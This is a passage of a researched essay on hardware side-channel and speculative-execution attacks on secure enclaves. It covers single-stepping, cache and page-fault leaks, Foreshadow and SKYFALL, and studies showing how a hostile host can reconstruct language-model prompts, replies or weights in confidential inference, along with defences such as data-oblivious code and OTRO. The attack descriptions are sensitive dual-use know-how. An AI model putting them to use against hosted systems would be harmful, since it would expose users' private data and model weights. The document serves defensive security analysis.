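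Hardware remedies for cache leaks either stop only some attacks or have serious drawbacks. After Foreshadow, a speculative-execution attack, Intel made its chips clear the smallest cache whenever an enclave stops. *Util::Lookup* (2021) describes an attack that used the large L3 cache instead. Clearing a cache between programs also doesn't stop an attacker who runs at the same time as the enclave, as in the attack by Brasser and colleagues. They considered switching caches off while an enclave runs, but judged that the slowdown might be prohibitive. Dividing the cache between programs would work better but needs a different chip design. A mind could rent a whole machine, at greater expense, but this would keep only other customers away from its caches, not the host.

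### Stopping a program after every instruction

Cache measurements are more informative if the attacker can take them at exactly the right moment. Every processor core has a timer that interrupts whatever is running, so that the operating system can share the core between programs. SGX-Step, a research tool that Van Bulck and colleagues introduced in 2017, times these interruptions so precisely that an SGX enclave stops after each instruction, which is called single-stepping. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had used the tool in 33 publications.

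Single-stepping lets the host count instructions. If a program runs five instructions when a secret bit is 1 and two when it is 0, the count reveals the bit, even if both branches are on the same page. The host can also check the caches after each instruction, or time the instruction to learn what kind it was.

*SEV-Step* brought single-stepping to AMD's SEV-SNP. The tool pauses the virtual machine after each step until the attacker is ready to continue. Wilke and colleagues combined it with a cache attack and recovered the key to an encrypted disk from a single recording. In *Lost in the Pages*, Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) used the tool to find out which program an SEV-SNP machine was running. They targeted an interpreter, which reads a program's instructions one at a time and carries out each using several processor instructions, leaving more traces. By combining single-stepping with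 page faults, they recovered more than 70% of the hidden program's code in most cases. A mind that ran on an interpreter might therefore reveal part of its design as well as its current activity.

Intel built a countermeasure into TDX. When an interruption arrives, the TDX module checks how far the virtual machine has moved through its code and how much time has passed. If both are suspiciously small, the module runs a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the hypervisor. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, defeated the check by slowing the processor down so that even one instruction took long enough to look normal. They also found that the countermeasure's extra instructions left traces in the cache, which let them count the instructions the virtual machine had run.

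Intel rated the single-stepping flaw reported in *TDXDown* (2024) at 2.5 out of 10 for severity and announced a repair in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, but declined to treat instruction counting as a flaw in TDX. The repair stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time, but Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues got past it in *TDXploit* (2025). They ran a second virtual machine to work out the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and steer its supposedly random behaviour. More than 99.99% of their steps were accurate, a higher rate than without the countermeasure, and each step took 3.7 milliseconds.

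The same researchers found a way to monitor the cache for any location in a TDX machine's memory. They recovered an AES key from 8,986 encryptions. When they added single-stepping, they needed only one recording to steal the secret behind one-time login codes.

### What it would mean for a mind to be paused

One step every 3.7 milliseconds is about 270 instructions a second. If a mind normally ran three billion instructions a second on one core, stepping through one second of its thinking would take about 128 days. Attackers avoid this by using page faults to find the short stretch of code they care about and stepping only through that. A host would probably do the same with a mind, perhaps waiting until it used a password or its software ran a small, well-understood routine for making a choice.

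The mind couldn't feel the pauses directly, because its sense of time would stop whenever the computation did. Its next thought would seem to follow immediately, even if the host had spent a day taking measurements between two instructions. A pause might not be unpleasant, but the mind would lose time in the outside world without having agreed to it.

The Flashbots post suggests that enclaves regularly report their progress to an outside party, which would treat delays as a possible attack and could penalise the host. This seems worthwhile for a mind with friends or a legal guardian. It would work much better against months of stepping than against a half-second pause, which the host could easily blame on a busy machine.

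### Warning the enclave that it was interrupted

Intel added a different defence, AEX-Notify, to SGX in 2023. After an interruption, the enclave runs a short routine of its own before continuing. The routine loads whatever the next instruction will need, so the instruction finishes too quickly for the host to stop the program immediately after it. The routine also adds a random delay to make the timing harder to predict.

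Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025), in *AEX-NStep*, showed that a host can still learn secrets without stopping the enclave after exactly one instruction. They switched off the core's caches to slow the enclave down and used hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once, to run their own program alongside it. By measuring how the two competed for the core, they could tell whether an interruption had arrived during the protective routine or after it.

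AEX-Notify did make attacks much slower. Reading a six-letter secret took eight hours and about 3.5 million interruptions, compared with less than a second and 73 interruptions without it. But Dutly and colleagues still recovered a cryptographic signing key. They collected data for 5 hours and 42 minutes, while the enclave produced 922,933 signatures, and then calculated the key in two more minutes. These enclaves ran hundreds of times more slowly than usual while their caches were off, which a business might notice but a mind hosted in one might not.

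The method that read the six letters averages over many runs, so the secret has to stay the same across them. The method used on the signing key can catch a secret that appears only once, but it detects only the longer of two possible paths through the code. If these limits carried over to minds, a memory the mind consulted often would be easier to extract than a passing thought, unless the host could rewind the mind and make it have the thought again.

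Turning off hyperthreading would remove the shared core that both methods use. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) has recommended this since its January 2023 edition. Attestation on both SGX and SEV-SNP lets a verifier check the setting. The change reduces performance across the whole machine, including for customers who don't use enclaves. Dutly and colleagues expect turning off hyperthreading to make their attack harder but do not claim that it would stop every variant. TDX has no equivalent of AEX-Notify. The Flashbots post argues that Intel should provide one, so that each program could set its own rules for when to continue and when to shut down.

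### Meters, clock speed and voltage

Processors also have built-in performance counters, which record events such as cache misses to help programmers find out why their software is slow. According to Berthilsson and Gehrmann, Gast and colleagues found 228 counters on SEV-SNP that the hypervisor could read while a protected virtual machine ran, and used them to recover 4,096-bit RSA keys. SGX hides the counters for an enclave's own activity, but Dutly and colleagues used one that covers the whole core.

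Energy meters can leak data in the same way, because a processor's energy use depends slightly on which instructions it runs and on the data it handles. PLATYPUS, an attack published in 2020, used the energy meter in Intel's processors to recover cryptographic keys from SGX enclaves. The meter updates too slowly to measure a single instruction, so the attack used SGX-Step to make the enclave repeat an instruction until the difference in energy use was measurable.

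Linux developers responded by letting only administrators read the meter. This protects people from other users of the machine but not from the host, who is the administrator. Intel also changed its microcode so that the readings no longer reveal differences in the data while SGX is in use. This change makes the meter less exact for anyone managing the machine's electricity use.

It is less clear how exposed AMD's current enclaves are. In *SEV-Step*, Wilke and colleagues describe an attack called PwrLeak that used AMD's power reporting to identify the types of instruction a virtual machine was running. Its developers had tried it only on the original SEV, and Wilke and colleagues were unsure whether it would work on later versions.

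Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits power use without a power meter. A processor close to its power limit lowers its clock speed by an amount that depends partly on the data it is processing. The same program therefore takes slightly longer with some data than with others, even if it uses the same number of clock cycles. Hertzbleed recovered keys by timing a server's replies over a network, even though specialists had written the code to run in constant time. Fixing the clock at a lower speed would reduce the leak but slow down everything on the machine. Intel and AMD instead advised programmers to disguise the data in vulnerable cryptographic code, but a mind's software may have no equivalent way to disguise its data.

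Plundervolt (2019), a related attack, makes the processor miscalculate. Some Intel chips let privileged software lower their voltage to save energy, but they make arithmetic mistakes if the voltage drops slightly too far. The attackers lowered the voltage while an SGX enclave was encrypting data and worked out the key from the faulty results. Schwarz and Gruss class this as a fault attack because the attacker changes the computation instead of only watching it.

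This attack would alter a hosted mind. The published version was too crude to implant a chosen belief, so the result would probably resemble random brain damage more than persuasion. Intel responded by locking the voltage control and letting attestation show that it is locked, so owners of these machines can no longer use it to save power. The lock covered only one route, and a later attack, PMFault, changed the voltage through the server's management hardware.

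### Data-oblivious code

Wilke and colleagues define the software remedy in *TDXdown* as code whose execution path and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. In the table example, the program would read all 256 entries every time and use arithmetic to keep only the one it needs. Every line of the table would then enter the cache whatever the value of $s$. Instead of choosing between two branches, the program runs both and discards one result. Loops always run for their maximum number of iterations.

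This works completely against an attacker who can see only which parts of memory a program accesses and how many instructions it runs, because the attacker sees the same thing for every secret. Wilke and colleagues write that it defeats all known side-channel attacks, but Hertzbleed is an exception.

The slowdown depends on the program. Each lookup in a table of 256 entries takes 256 reads instead of one, which is often tolerable. A mind that kept a million memories in a similar table would have to read all million to recall one. Oblivious RAM needs fewer reads. It moves and re-encrypts data after each access, so that the host sees a pattern that looks random. However, the program must keep a secret record of where everything is, and using that record can itself leak information. Brasser and colleagues thought that this made the technique impractical for protecting caches on SGX. They also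 cite an automatic tool for hiding page use that could slow programs by up to 4,000 times, enough to stretch one second of a mind's thought to more than an hour.

Some large computations are already nearly data-oblivious. Multiplying two big grids of numbers takes the same steps whatever the numbers are. A brain emulation that updated every simulated neuron at each tick of its clock would also access memory in a fixed pattern. If it saved work by updating only the neurons affected by recent activity, the host might be able to see which parts of the brain were busy. A designer could therefore gain some privacy by updating every neuron, though this could take much more computation if most neurons are inactive most of the time. No one has measured either design in an enclave.

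### Whether programmers can be left to deal with it

Both vendors leave defending against side channels to the enclave's programmers. In its reply to *TDXdown*, Intel pointed out that the attacked cryptographic libraries had flaws of their own, which their maintainers needed to fix.

Single-stepping only magnifies differences that are already in the program, so a program that behaves identically for every secret doesn't depend on hardware defences against single-stepping. Those defences have a poor record. T-SGX, an early academic defence against page-fault attacks, relied on a processor feature that Intel later disabled on many chips. AEX-Notify and two versions of the TDX countermeasure have also fallen short.

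But the libraries were wolfSSL and OpenSSL, whose developers specialise in cryptography and know about timing attacks. Both still leaked part of a secret number used to make signatures. In an older version of wolfSSL, the developers had written the code to perform the same operations for every bit, but the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, produced paths of different lengths. Dutly and colleagues compiled that version again and still found a difference of two instructions. They estimated that using it to recover a key would take between 15 days and 30 years of processor time, which an attacker could spread over many machines.

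Leaks also occur in code that has little to do with cryptography. *Util::Lookup* examined the routine that converts a private key from text into numbers when a program loads it. The routine used a lookup table, and each character of the key determined which entry it read. The key could therefore leak while it was being loaded, even if the encryption itself was perfectly data-oblivious.

Schwarz and Gruss point out that the attacker controls the operating system, while the defender is a program with ordinary privileges. Code that was safe enough on a normal computer may therefore become unsafe in an enclave. The TDXRay researchers say developers lack practical tools for measuring what a large program leaks, which makes such problems hard to find.

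The advice to programmers also conflicts with the main selling point of TDX and SEV-SNP, which is that existing software can run in them almost unchanged. Programs such as Linux, databases and spell-checkers aren't designed to hide their memory accesses from the host. Xu and colleagues warned in 2015 that the sensitive data in such programs is larger and more spread out than a cryptographic key, so identifying all of it may require an exhaustive analysis.

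The vendors' claim is reasonable for a few hundred lines of cryptography, although experts keep making mistakes even there. No one has done what it would require for a mind running on a full operating system. A more realistic plan might be to design the mind's central computation with a fixed pattern of memory use from the start, and keep as little other software as possible near its secrets. Someone would then have to check the compiled program, not just its source code, and repeat the check whenever the compiler or the mind's software changed.

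## Testing what a language model in an enclave gives away

Language models are the closest existing case to a digital mind in an enclave. Companies already run them in confidential virtual machines, and researchers have measured what a hostile host can learn. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large matrices, which accesses the same memory whatever the text is about. The leaks found so far come mainly from the steps around that arithmetic and from shortcuts that skip part of it.

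### How companies run models privately

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running the model on a request is called inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how to do this without showing the host the weights or the conversation. The enclave starts with a general-purpose loading program that anyone can inspect. A key server releases the key to the encrypted weights only after attestation, and the user's software encrypts each message so that only the enclave can read it.

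For an AI system with thoughts worth protecting, the weights might matter more than any single conversation, because anyone who has them can run a copy. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider training inside an enclave so that even the model's owner never has the weights in readable form, which attestation alone can't ensure.

The protection also has to cover the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. An ordinary GPU can be attached to the processor's enclave, but data then travels between the two unencrypted. The alternative is a GPU with its own protections, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer Blackwell chips, which *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists. These chips produce their own attestation reports and keep each virtual machine's data in isolated memory. Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying services on such hardware,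 including Meta's summaries of WhatsApp messages.

The main processor (CPU) still splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The GPU processes the prompt and produces the reply one token at a time, and the CPU turns those tokens back into text. In some systems the CPU also looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

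### Rebuilding prompts from memory accesses

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host can reconstruct a user's prompt by watching which memory an Intel TDX machine uses as it splits the prompt into tokens. The tool uses page faults to find which page the enclave needs, then checks the cache to see which 64-byte lines of that page it used. TDX returns a meaningless pattern when the host tries to read enclave memory, but the attempt takes longer if the enclave has recently used that line, so the host can tell from the timing which lines were used.

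These accesses reveal text because the tokenizer, the program that splits the prompt into fragments, looks up fragments in a table where each has its own fixed place. The tokenizer reads a short chain of entries until it finds a match, so the last entry it reads is normally the fragment it was looking for. Most models' vocabularies are public, and privately adapted models usually keep the vocabulary of the model they started from. A host can therefore translate places into text without having the weights.

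The host first has to find the table, which is scattered across the enclave's memory. Hornetz and colleagues found it by sending test prompts and watching which pages the program accessed. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, and finding them all took about six hours. The layout then stayed the same until the program restarted. A host able to talk to a mind could presumably prepare the same way.

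For the main experiment, they assumed that the host had already found the table. They ran 500 short questions through each of two small models, once per question, and used another language model to clean up the recovered text. They scored each result as

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(P, P')}{\max(|P|, |P'|)}$$

where $P$ is the original prompt, $P'$ is the recovered one, and $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The average was 91.5% for Llama 3.2, with 287 prompts recovered perfectly. For Google's Gemma 3 it was 94.2%, with 316 perfect. Tokenizing a prompt under observation took 62 milliseconds on average for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

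Hornetz and colleagues also tried longer prompts containing invented customer records. They recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the records with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

The target was a test program with a single virtual processor, not a commercial service. A service handling many users at once might produce traces that are harder to separate. Moving the model to a GPU wouldn't help, because tokenization would normally stay on the CPU. The step that turns a reply back into text probably leaks in a similar way, but Hornetz and colleagues didn't test an attack on it.

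The researchers informed Intel and six AI companies in November 2025. Intel replied in April 2026 that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if its developers follow Intel's advice on side channels. AMD considers these techniques out of scope for SEV-SNP and said the work revealed no new vulnerabilities in its products. The experiments used only Intel chips, so they provide no accuracy figures for AMD chips.

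Intel is right that software can close this leak, as the repairs described below show. But the tokenizer came from llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program, and the researchers attacked it in an unmodified virtual machine. TDX is designed to run existing software without changes, so anyone who moved llama.cpp into it that way would have the same leak.

### Reading what the model writes

A model feeds each token it produces back into itself before choosing the next one, so if the CPU looks up each token's embedding, the order of the lookups reveals the reply.

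In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) watched these lookups from another program on the same processor. From a single run they recovered 80–90% of a randomly generated API key (a password that programs use), but at most about 40% of ordinary English text. The attacker has to choose which tokens to watch, and watching more of them makes it easier to miss one. Keys use few distinct tokens, so the attacker can watch most of them.

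In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program with no special privileges on the victim's computer. The replies they recovered differed from the originals by 5.2% on average, measured by character changes, and the prompts by 17.3%. Prompts were harder to recover because the model processes all their tokens together, which scrambles the order of the lookups, so the researchers trained language models to put the words back in order.

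Neither group attacked an enclave. Both attacks needed the spy program to share the physical memory that held the model's weights, and an enclave's private memory should prevent that sharing. However, a TDX host can use TDXRay's techniques to watch individual cache lines without sharing memory, so an embedding table on the CPU would probably be exposed too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Those tokens go through the same lookups, so a host might read the reasoning even if the service never showed it to the user.

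### Models that skip inactive neurons

A neuron in a language model calculates one number and passes it on through its own set of weights. If the number is zero, those weights have no effect, and the program can save time by not loading them. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the models of this type it examined, a neuron was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens on average.

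When a model skips neurons, which memory it reads depends on the text. Jo and colleagues exploited this in a TDX machine that ran five models on its CPU. Each neuron's weights took up 6 or 8 kilobytes, more than a page, so page faults were enough to show which neurons were active. They watched only 100 neurons in the first layer, less than 0.03% of such neurons in each model.

A small number of neurons can identify a token because each neuron's state, on or off, narrows down the possibilities. With $k$ neurons there are $2^k$ possible patterns, so 15 neurons, with $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns, could in principle distinguish all 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabulary tested. In practice, about 30 neurons were enough for four of the five models. The fifth, whose neurons were active least often, needed 80 or more. The attackers used their own copy of each model to guess likely next tokens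 and accepted the first one that would produce the observed pattern.

The attack recovered both prompts and replies, and needed no test prompts. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The attack slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. Its mistakes were plausible, such as "19 April 2001" in place of "19 April 1984", because they were guesses from the attackers' copy of the model. A host might therefore read most of a conversation correctly but be confidently wrong about a detail that matters.

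Private adaptation of the models gave little protection. Jo and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the busiest half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the host couldn't observe them. The attack still recovered the text perfectly from three of the five models by watching 50 neurons. It needed 400 neurons to score about 0.90 on the fourth model, and it failed almost completely on the fifth.

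### Encrypted memory and network traffic

Some attacks use the encrypted data itself, since writing the same value to the same address again produces the same encrypted text. *CipherSteal* uses these patterns to recover the inputs of neural networks shielded by enclaves. Its published material includes thousands of examples and vulnerable modules from common software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) targets the weights instead, and the networks it reconstructed reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. Stealing a digital mind's weights this way might produce an imitation that behaves similarly in many situations but is not an exact copy.

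These attacks require the host to see the encrypted text. TDX hides it from software, and AMD's current chips can too, but someone with equipment attached to the memory could still record it.

Network traffic is visible to many more people, including internet providers. Encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its size:

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + \text{a constant}$$

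Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so an observer sees a sequence of sizes and delays. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such sequences from 28 commercial models to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated ones.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well this would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the target topic. For 17 of the models, an observer could identify 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms. Random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. The researchers tested only one topic, and the attack reveals only the subject of a conversation, not its words. They didn't attack an enclave, but an enclave would make no difference if the service inside it sent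 its replies the same way.

| Source | What leaked | Signal | Run against an enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Prompts | Tokenizer's memory accesses | Yes, Intel TDX |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Replies | Embedding lookups in the cache | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Embedding lookups in the cache | No |
| Jo and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Which neurons' weights the program loads | Yes, Intel TDX |
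| *CipherSteal* | Inputs to neural networks | Patterns in encrypted memory | Aimed at networks in enclaves |
| McDonald and Bar Or | Topic of conversation | Packet sizes and timing | No |

### A test for a particular system

These experiments suggest a test that someone could apply to any model, or eventually any mind, before trusting an enclave with it:

1. List every step whose memory accesses, timing or output size depends on the content.
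2. Run each step on the real hardware with different content of the same length, and record what the host can see. If the records differ by more than the usual noise, the step leaks.
3. Rewrite or remove the steps that leak.
4. Measure the slowdown under realistic conditions, then record the repaired system again.

Operations that leak information are easy to overlook. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that many machine-learning libraries implement activation functions, which determine how strongly a neuron responds, with memory accesses that depend on the data. These accesses can expose a network's hidden weights in an enclave, even though the functions look like plain arithmetic. Jo and colleagues also warn about several methods that some services and models use to save time: reusing calculations from earlier prompts, sending each token to only a few of a model's many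 sub-networks, and having a smaller model draft text for the larger one to check.

For the second step, Hornetz and colleagues have published TDXRay's code so that developers can test their own systems. A clean result would mean only that TDXRay found no leaks. For example, leaks through patterns in encrypted memory need a separate check because, as *Cipherfix* points out, constant-time code doesn't stop them.

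### Two repairs to the tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table with a data-oblivious one. Converting a token took between 52 and 369 times as long as with an ordinary table. Each conversion still took only microseconds, so they consider the delay acceptable for short prompts, where running the model takes far longer. They measured this on a desktop processor, not in an enclave.

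Lee and colleagues consider the same approach impractical, mainly because they looked at much longer prompts. In their tests, a similar table made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of a reply, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

Their own design, OTRO, stores the table in a secret random order and never reads the same position twice before reshuffling. If the program needs an entry again, it gets the entry from a small private store, which it searches in full every time, and reads an unused dummy position so that the host sees nothing unusual. The reads take little work, but the reshuffling is slow, and its work grows in proportion to $N \log^2 N$ for a table of $N$ entries.

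A tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO can avoid most of the waiting by keeping several copies in different orders and reshuffling one while it looks up tokens in another. It also splits long prompts into pieces so that the CPU can prepare one piece while the GPU processes the previous one.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a TDX machine with an H100. With prompts of 2,000 words, the first token took about twice as long as without protection, though still only about a quarter of a second. With 100,000 words, three of the four models were 2–4% faster than their unprotected versions, because working in pieces saved more time than the protection added. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts because its GPU work finished too quickly to hide the time spent reshuffling. The extra copies used 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

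Besides changing the table, Lee and colleagues had to turn off a store of recent results and a shortcut for whole words, because both behaved differently depending on the prompt.

OTRO still reveals the length of a prompt. To measure how much this gives away, Lee and colleagues imagined a host that knows the prompt comes from a list of 20,000 equally likely prompts. The host starts with $\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14.3$ bits of uncertainty. Knowing the length in bytes leaves 5.54 bits, or about 46 candidates. Also knowing the number of table lookups would leave 1.60 bits, or about three candidates, so OTRO adds dummy lookups until the count reveals almost nothing beyond the length. A real host wouldn't have such a list, but might still guess a lot from the length of a familiar kind of message.

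The design's security depends on a proof about what an attacker can see in memory and the cache. The proof doesn't cover processing time, and one comparison in the code still takes a different path depending on the data. Lee and colleagues say that the attacker they considered can't see this, but that it could matter to one who watches how the processor predicts branches.

### What carries over to an emulated brain

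Nobody has tested a brain emulation in an enclave, so we can only infer from language models. Dense arithmetic gives a language model a fixed pattern of memory use. An emulation that updated every neuron at every step would also have a fixed pattern, although power use and encrypted memory could still leak information.

A simulation that updated only active neurons would resemble the models that Jo and colleagues attacked. If each neuron had 5,000 connections and each connection took four bytes to store, one neuron's connections would fill about five memory pages, so a host could watch individual neurons through page faults alone. If the simulation stored its data in a different order, the host might see only which regions were busy.

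The host would find an emulation's activity harder to interpret than a language model's. Jo and colleagues had copies of the models and a fixed list of tokens to try. A host that held an emulation only in encrypted form would have no copy to compare, and there is no list of the thoughts a brain can have. However, a host that supplied the emulation's surroundings would know what the emulation was seeing and hearing, so it could record the activity during known experiences and look for the same patterns later. This might reveal a mood or the recognition of a familiar face long before it revealed a train of thought.

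OTRO's method probably wouldn't transfer to the brain itself, because it depends on data that never changes. A brain that learns keeps changing its connections, so every copy would soon be out of date. Other kinds of oblivious memory allow changes but have more overhead. An emulation would need them for most of its work, whereas unprotected tokenization accounts for only 3–10% of the wait for a language model's first token. Updating every neuron may be better, though if 5% of neurons were active at a time, this could take up to 20 times as much computation as updating only those. The equivalent shortcut in language models saves at most about half the time, so giving it up adds much less overhead there.

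Running the whole simulation on protected GPUs could hide its memory accesses from the host's software. Lee and colleagues assume this when they treat the GPU's memory as trusted, but they didn't test it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side channels in protected GPUs among the risks.

The software that handled the emulation's speech and senses would need its own checks. If it turned text into signals with ordinary lookup tables, it could leak conversations as a tokenizer does, even if the simulated brain leaked nothing. This software would probably be small enough to fix with existing methods. The emulation could also send messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, with filler when it had nothing to say. That would hide the length and timing of its replies, but it would slow every conversation a little and use more bandwidth.

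## Keeping up with speculative-execution flaws

Some attacks exploit processor flaws to read an enclave's memory and registers directly, so a host could use them even on a mind whose memory accesses never depended on its thoughts. The mind's programmers can do little about most of these flaws, so its privacy depends on how soon the vendor fixes them and the host installs the fixes.

### Why discarded work leaves traces

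A processor can carry out hundreds of simple instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from memory, so it works ahead instead of waiting, which is called speculative execution. It predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions there, or it passes a value to later instructions before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to read that value. If the prediction was wrong or the check fails, the processor discards the results, and the program continues as though the extra instructions had never run.

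The caches, however, keep whatever those instructions loaded. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret byte $s$, a number from 0 to 255, and then load entry $s$ from a table with 256 entries, each in its own cache line. Entry $s$ stays in the cache after the processor discards $s$. The attacker then times a read of every entry. If only entry 83 loads quickly, the secret byte was 83.

In the most serious versions, the attacker's own code does all of this. Data-oblivious code in the enclave is then no defence.

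### Foreshadow

Spectre and Meltdown, the first widely known attacks of this kind, became public in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. It didn't work on SGX, because a program that tries to read an enclave from outside gets a meaningless value, so later instructions have nothing secret to use. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues found a way around this in *Foreshadow* (2018).

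Foreshadow starts like a page-fault attack, with one of the enclave's pages marked as missing. Reading a missing page should fail, but the affected Intel chips briefly kept using the physical address still in the page table. They looked it up in the L1 cache, the one nearest the core, before SGX's own check could apply. If the enclave's data was there, the failing read received it unencrypted for long enough to leave a trace, and the attacker inferred the value from timing.

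SGX lets the host's operating system move an enclave's pages out to ordinary memory in encrypted form and bring them back later, which puts their decrypted contents into the cache. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that this lets an attacker choose which data to read without running the enclave. Foreshadow would therefore have let the host read a mind's memory even while the mind was paused.

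Van Bulck and colleagues could read the entire memory of enclaves, including those Intel supplies to sign attestation reports. They extracted Intel's attestation keys and used them to convince a remote verifier that code running outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave. The attack also exposes sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt the data they store on disk. A host with a sealing key can alter that data and seal it again without the owner being able to tell. If a digital mind kept its memories in sealed storage, the host could have changed them before the mind restarted.

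Van Bulck and colleagues point out that the attack works even if the enclave's program is "perfect" and has no side channels of its own. The attack is also unlikely to leave evidence in the machine's logs, which the host could edit anyway.

Two teams discovered the flaw independently. The first, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, told Intel on 3 January 2018, and the second did so on 23 January. A state agency might also have found it, since two academic groups did at almost the same time, though that is speculation. While investigating, Intel discovered related flaws that let one ordinary virtual machine read the data of another on the same computer.

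### The attacks that followed on Intel chips

SgxPectre, developed by other researchers at about the same time as Foreshadow, applied Spectre to enclaves. The attacker trains the processor's branch predictor so that it mispredicts a branch inside the enclave, and the processor speculatively runs a "gadget" the attacker has chosen. A gadget is a short sequence of instructions, already in the enclave's program, that reads a secret and leaves a trace of it in the cache. SgxPectre is weaker than Foreshadow because programmers can remove the gadgets. Compilers can also insert barrier instructions that stop speculation at dangerous points, and Intel added controls that limit how one program can influence another's branch predictions.

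In 2019 several groups found that data also leaked from small buffers inside the processor, which hold values on their way to or from memory. Load value injection, published in 2020, reversed these leaks. The attacker puts a value into a buffer, and the enclave's program briefly receives it instead of the one it tried to load. If the program then uses that value as an address, it reads whatever secret the attacker has pointed it to, and a second memory access leaves the trace. This attack also needs a gadget, but a suitable one can start with almost any read from memory, so the barriers have to go in many more places.

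CacheOut (2020) gave attackers back much of what they had lost when Intel fixed Foreshadow. The buffer attacks of 2019 could catch only data that happened to be moving. CacheOut pushed chosen data out of the cache and into a leaky buffer, so the attacker could again pick what to read. The attack needed no gadget, and the enclave's programmer could not prevent it. SGAxe used this flaw to forge its reports.

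ÆPIC Leak (2022) read enclave data directly, without using speculation or timing. Software controls the APIC, the part of the processor that manages interrupts, by reading and writing at certain addresses. On the affected chips, reading some unused addresses in that range returned data left over from transfers between the caches. Because an ordinary read returned the secret itself, the attacker had no noise to filter out. According to van Schaik and colleagues, the attack could recover three-quarters of the data in every second cache line, or about 37% of an enclave's memory, as well as its registers. An attacker who copied a mind this way would get a copy with many small gaps. If a cryptographic key fell in a gap, the attacker might still recover it when it passed through a register.

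Downfall (2023) leaked the contents of vector registers, which hold several numbers at once so that the processor can perform the same operation on all of them. Encryption uses these registers, and so does most large-scale arithmetic on a CPU. The designs in the previous section that would give a mind a fixed pattern of memory use depend on this kind of arithmetic. On an affected chip, such a mind might have leaked the values of its simulated neurons through Downfall, even if its memory accesses didn't reveal which neurons were active. No one has tried this attack on a neural simulation.

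### AMD's turn

On 8 July 2025 AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that can leak data through the timing of instructions. They involve a shortcut in the L1 cache, where each line of data can sit in one of several places, called ways. Checking every way would be slow, so the chip calculates a short hash of the requested address, called a µtag, and uses it to predict the right one. Two different addresses can have the same µtag. The prediction then points to someone else's data, and the processor may start working with it before it finishes checking the full address.

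The 2025 attacks used µtags that the chip calculates from virtual addresses, the private addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reports that AMD's chips also calculate µtags from physical addresses and from addresses that only the processor uses. An attacker can therefore choose one of its own addresses to match data that no program outside the enclave should be able to reach.

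SKYFALL, which became public in November 2026, combines this with a gap in AMD's earlier repairs. When a hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine, the processor loads part of the machine's saved state into the cache. If the hypervisor deliberately makes the start fail, the processor skips its usual clean-up, and the hypervisor can read the data left behind. In laboratory tests on AMD's EPYC server chips, the researchers recovered a protected machine's saved register values and the key to its encrypted disk.

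The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that, for the second test, the researchers changed the virtual machine's operating system so that it would pause just when the disk key was in the registers. This made the test easier than a real attack, because a real host couldn't make that change without altering the measurement in the attestation report. The researchers say that a host could instead use single-stepping to reach the same moment. That is plausible given how well single-stepping works on SEV-SNP, but it would make the attack slower and more complicated. The attack also needs control of the hypervisor, so another customer on the same machine couldn't use it.

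Leaking the disk key would probably harm a mind more than leaking the contents of its registers. A core's registers hold a few kilobytes at most, so a host that repeatedly stopped the mind and read them to follow its thoughts would get only tiny samples. The disk key is about 32 bytes, but it could decrypt everything the mind had stored.

*SKYFALL* also describes recovering AMD's microcode updates in decrypted form. Outsiders who can read a vendor's fixes can look for mistakes in them, although this doesn't directly expose a mind. Such access would help independent researchers as much as attackers.

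### How a repair restores trust

Vendors can often change the behaviour of chips they have already sold by issuing new microcode. Many repairs clear a cache or buffer whenever an enclave stops running, so that nothing remains for the host to read. If several cores share the leaky buffer, the repair may also let only one core use it at a time. Foreshadow and the buffer attacks of 2019 also required owners to turn off hyperthreading, because a program sharing the enclave's core could otherwise read data while the enclave was still running.

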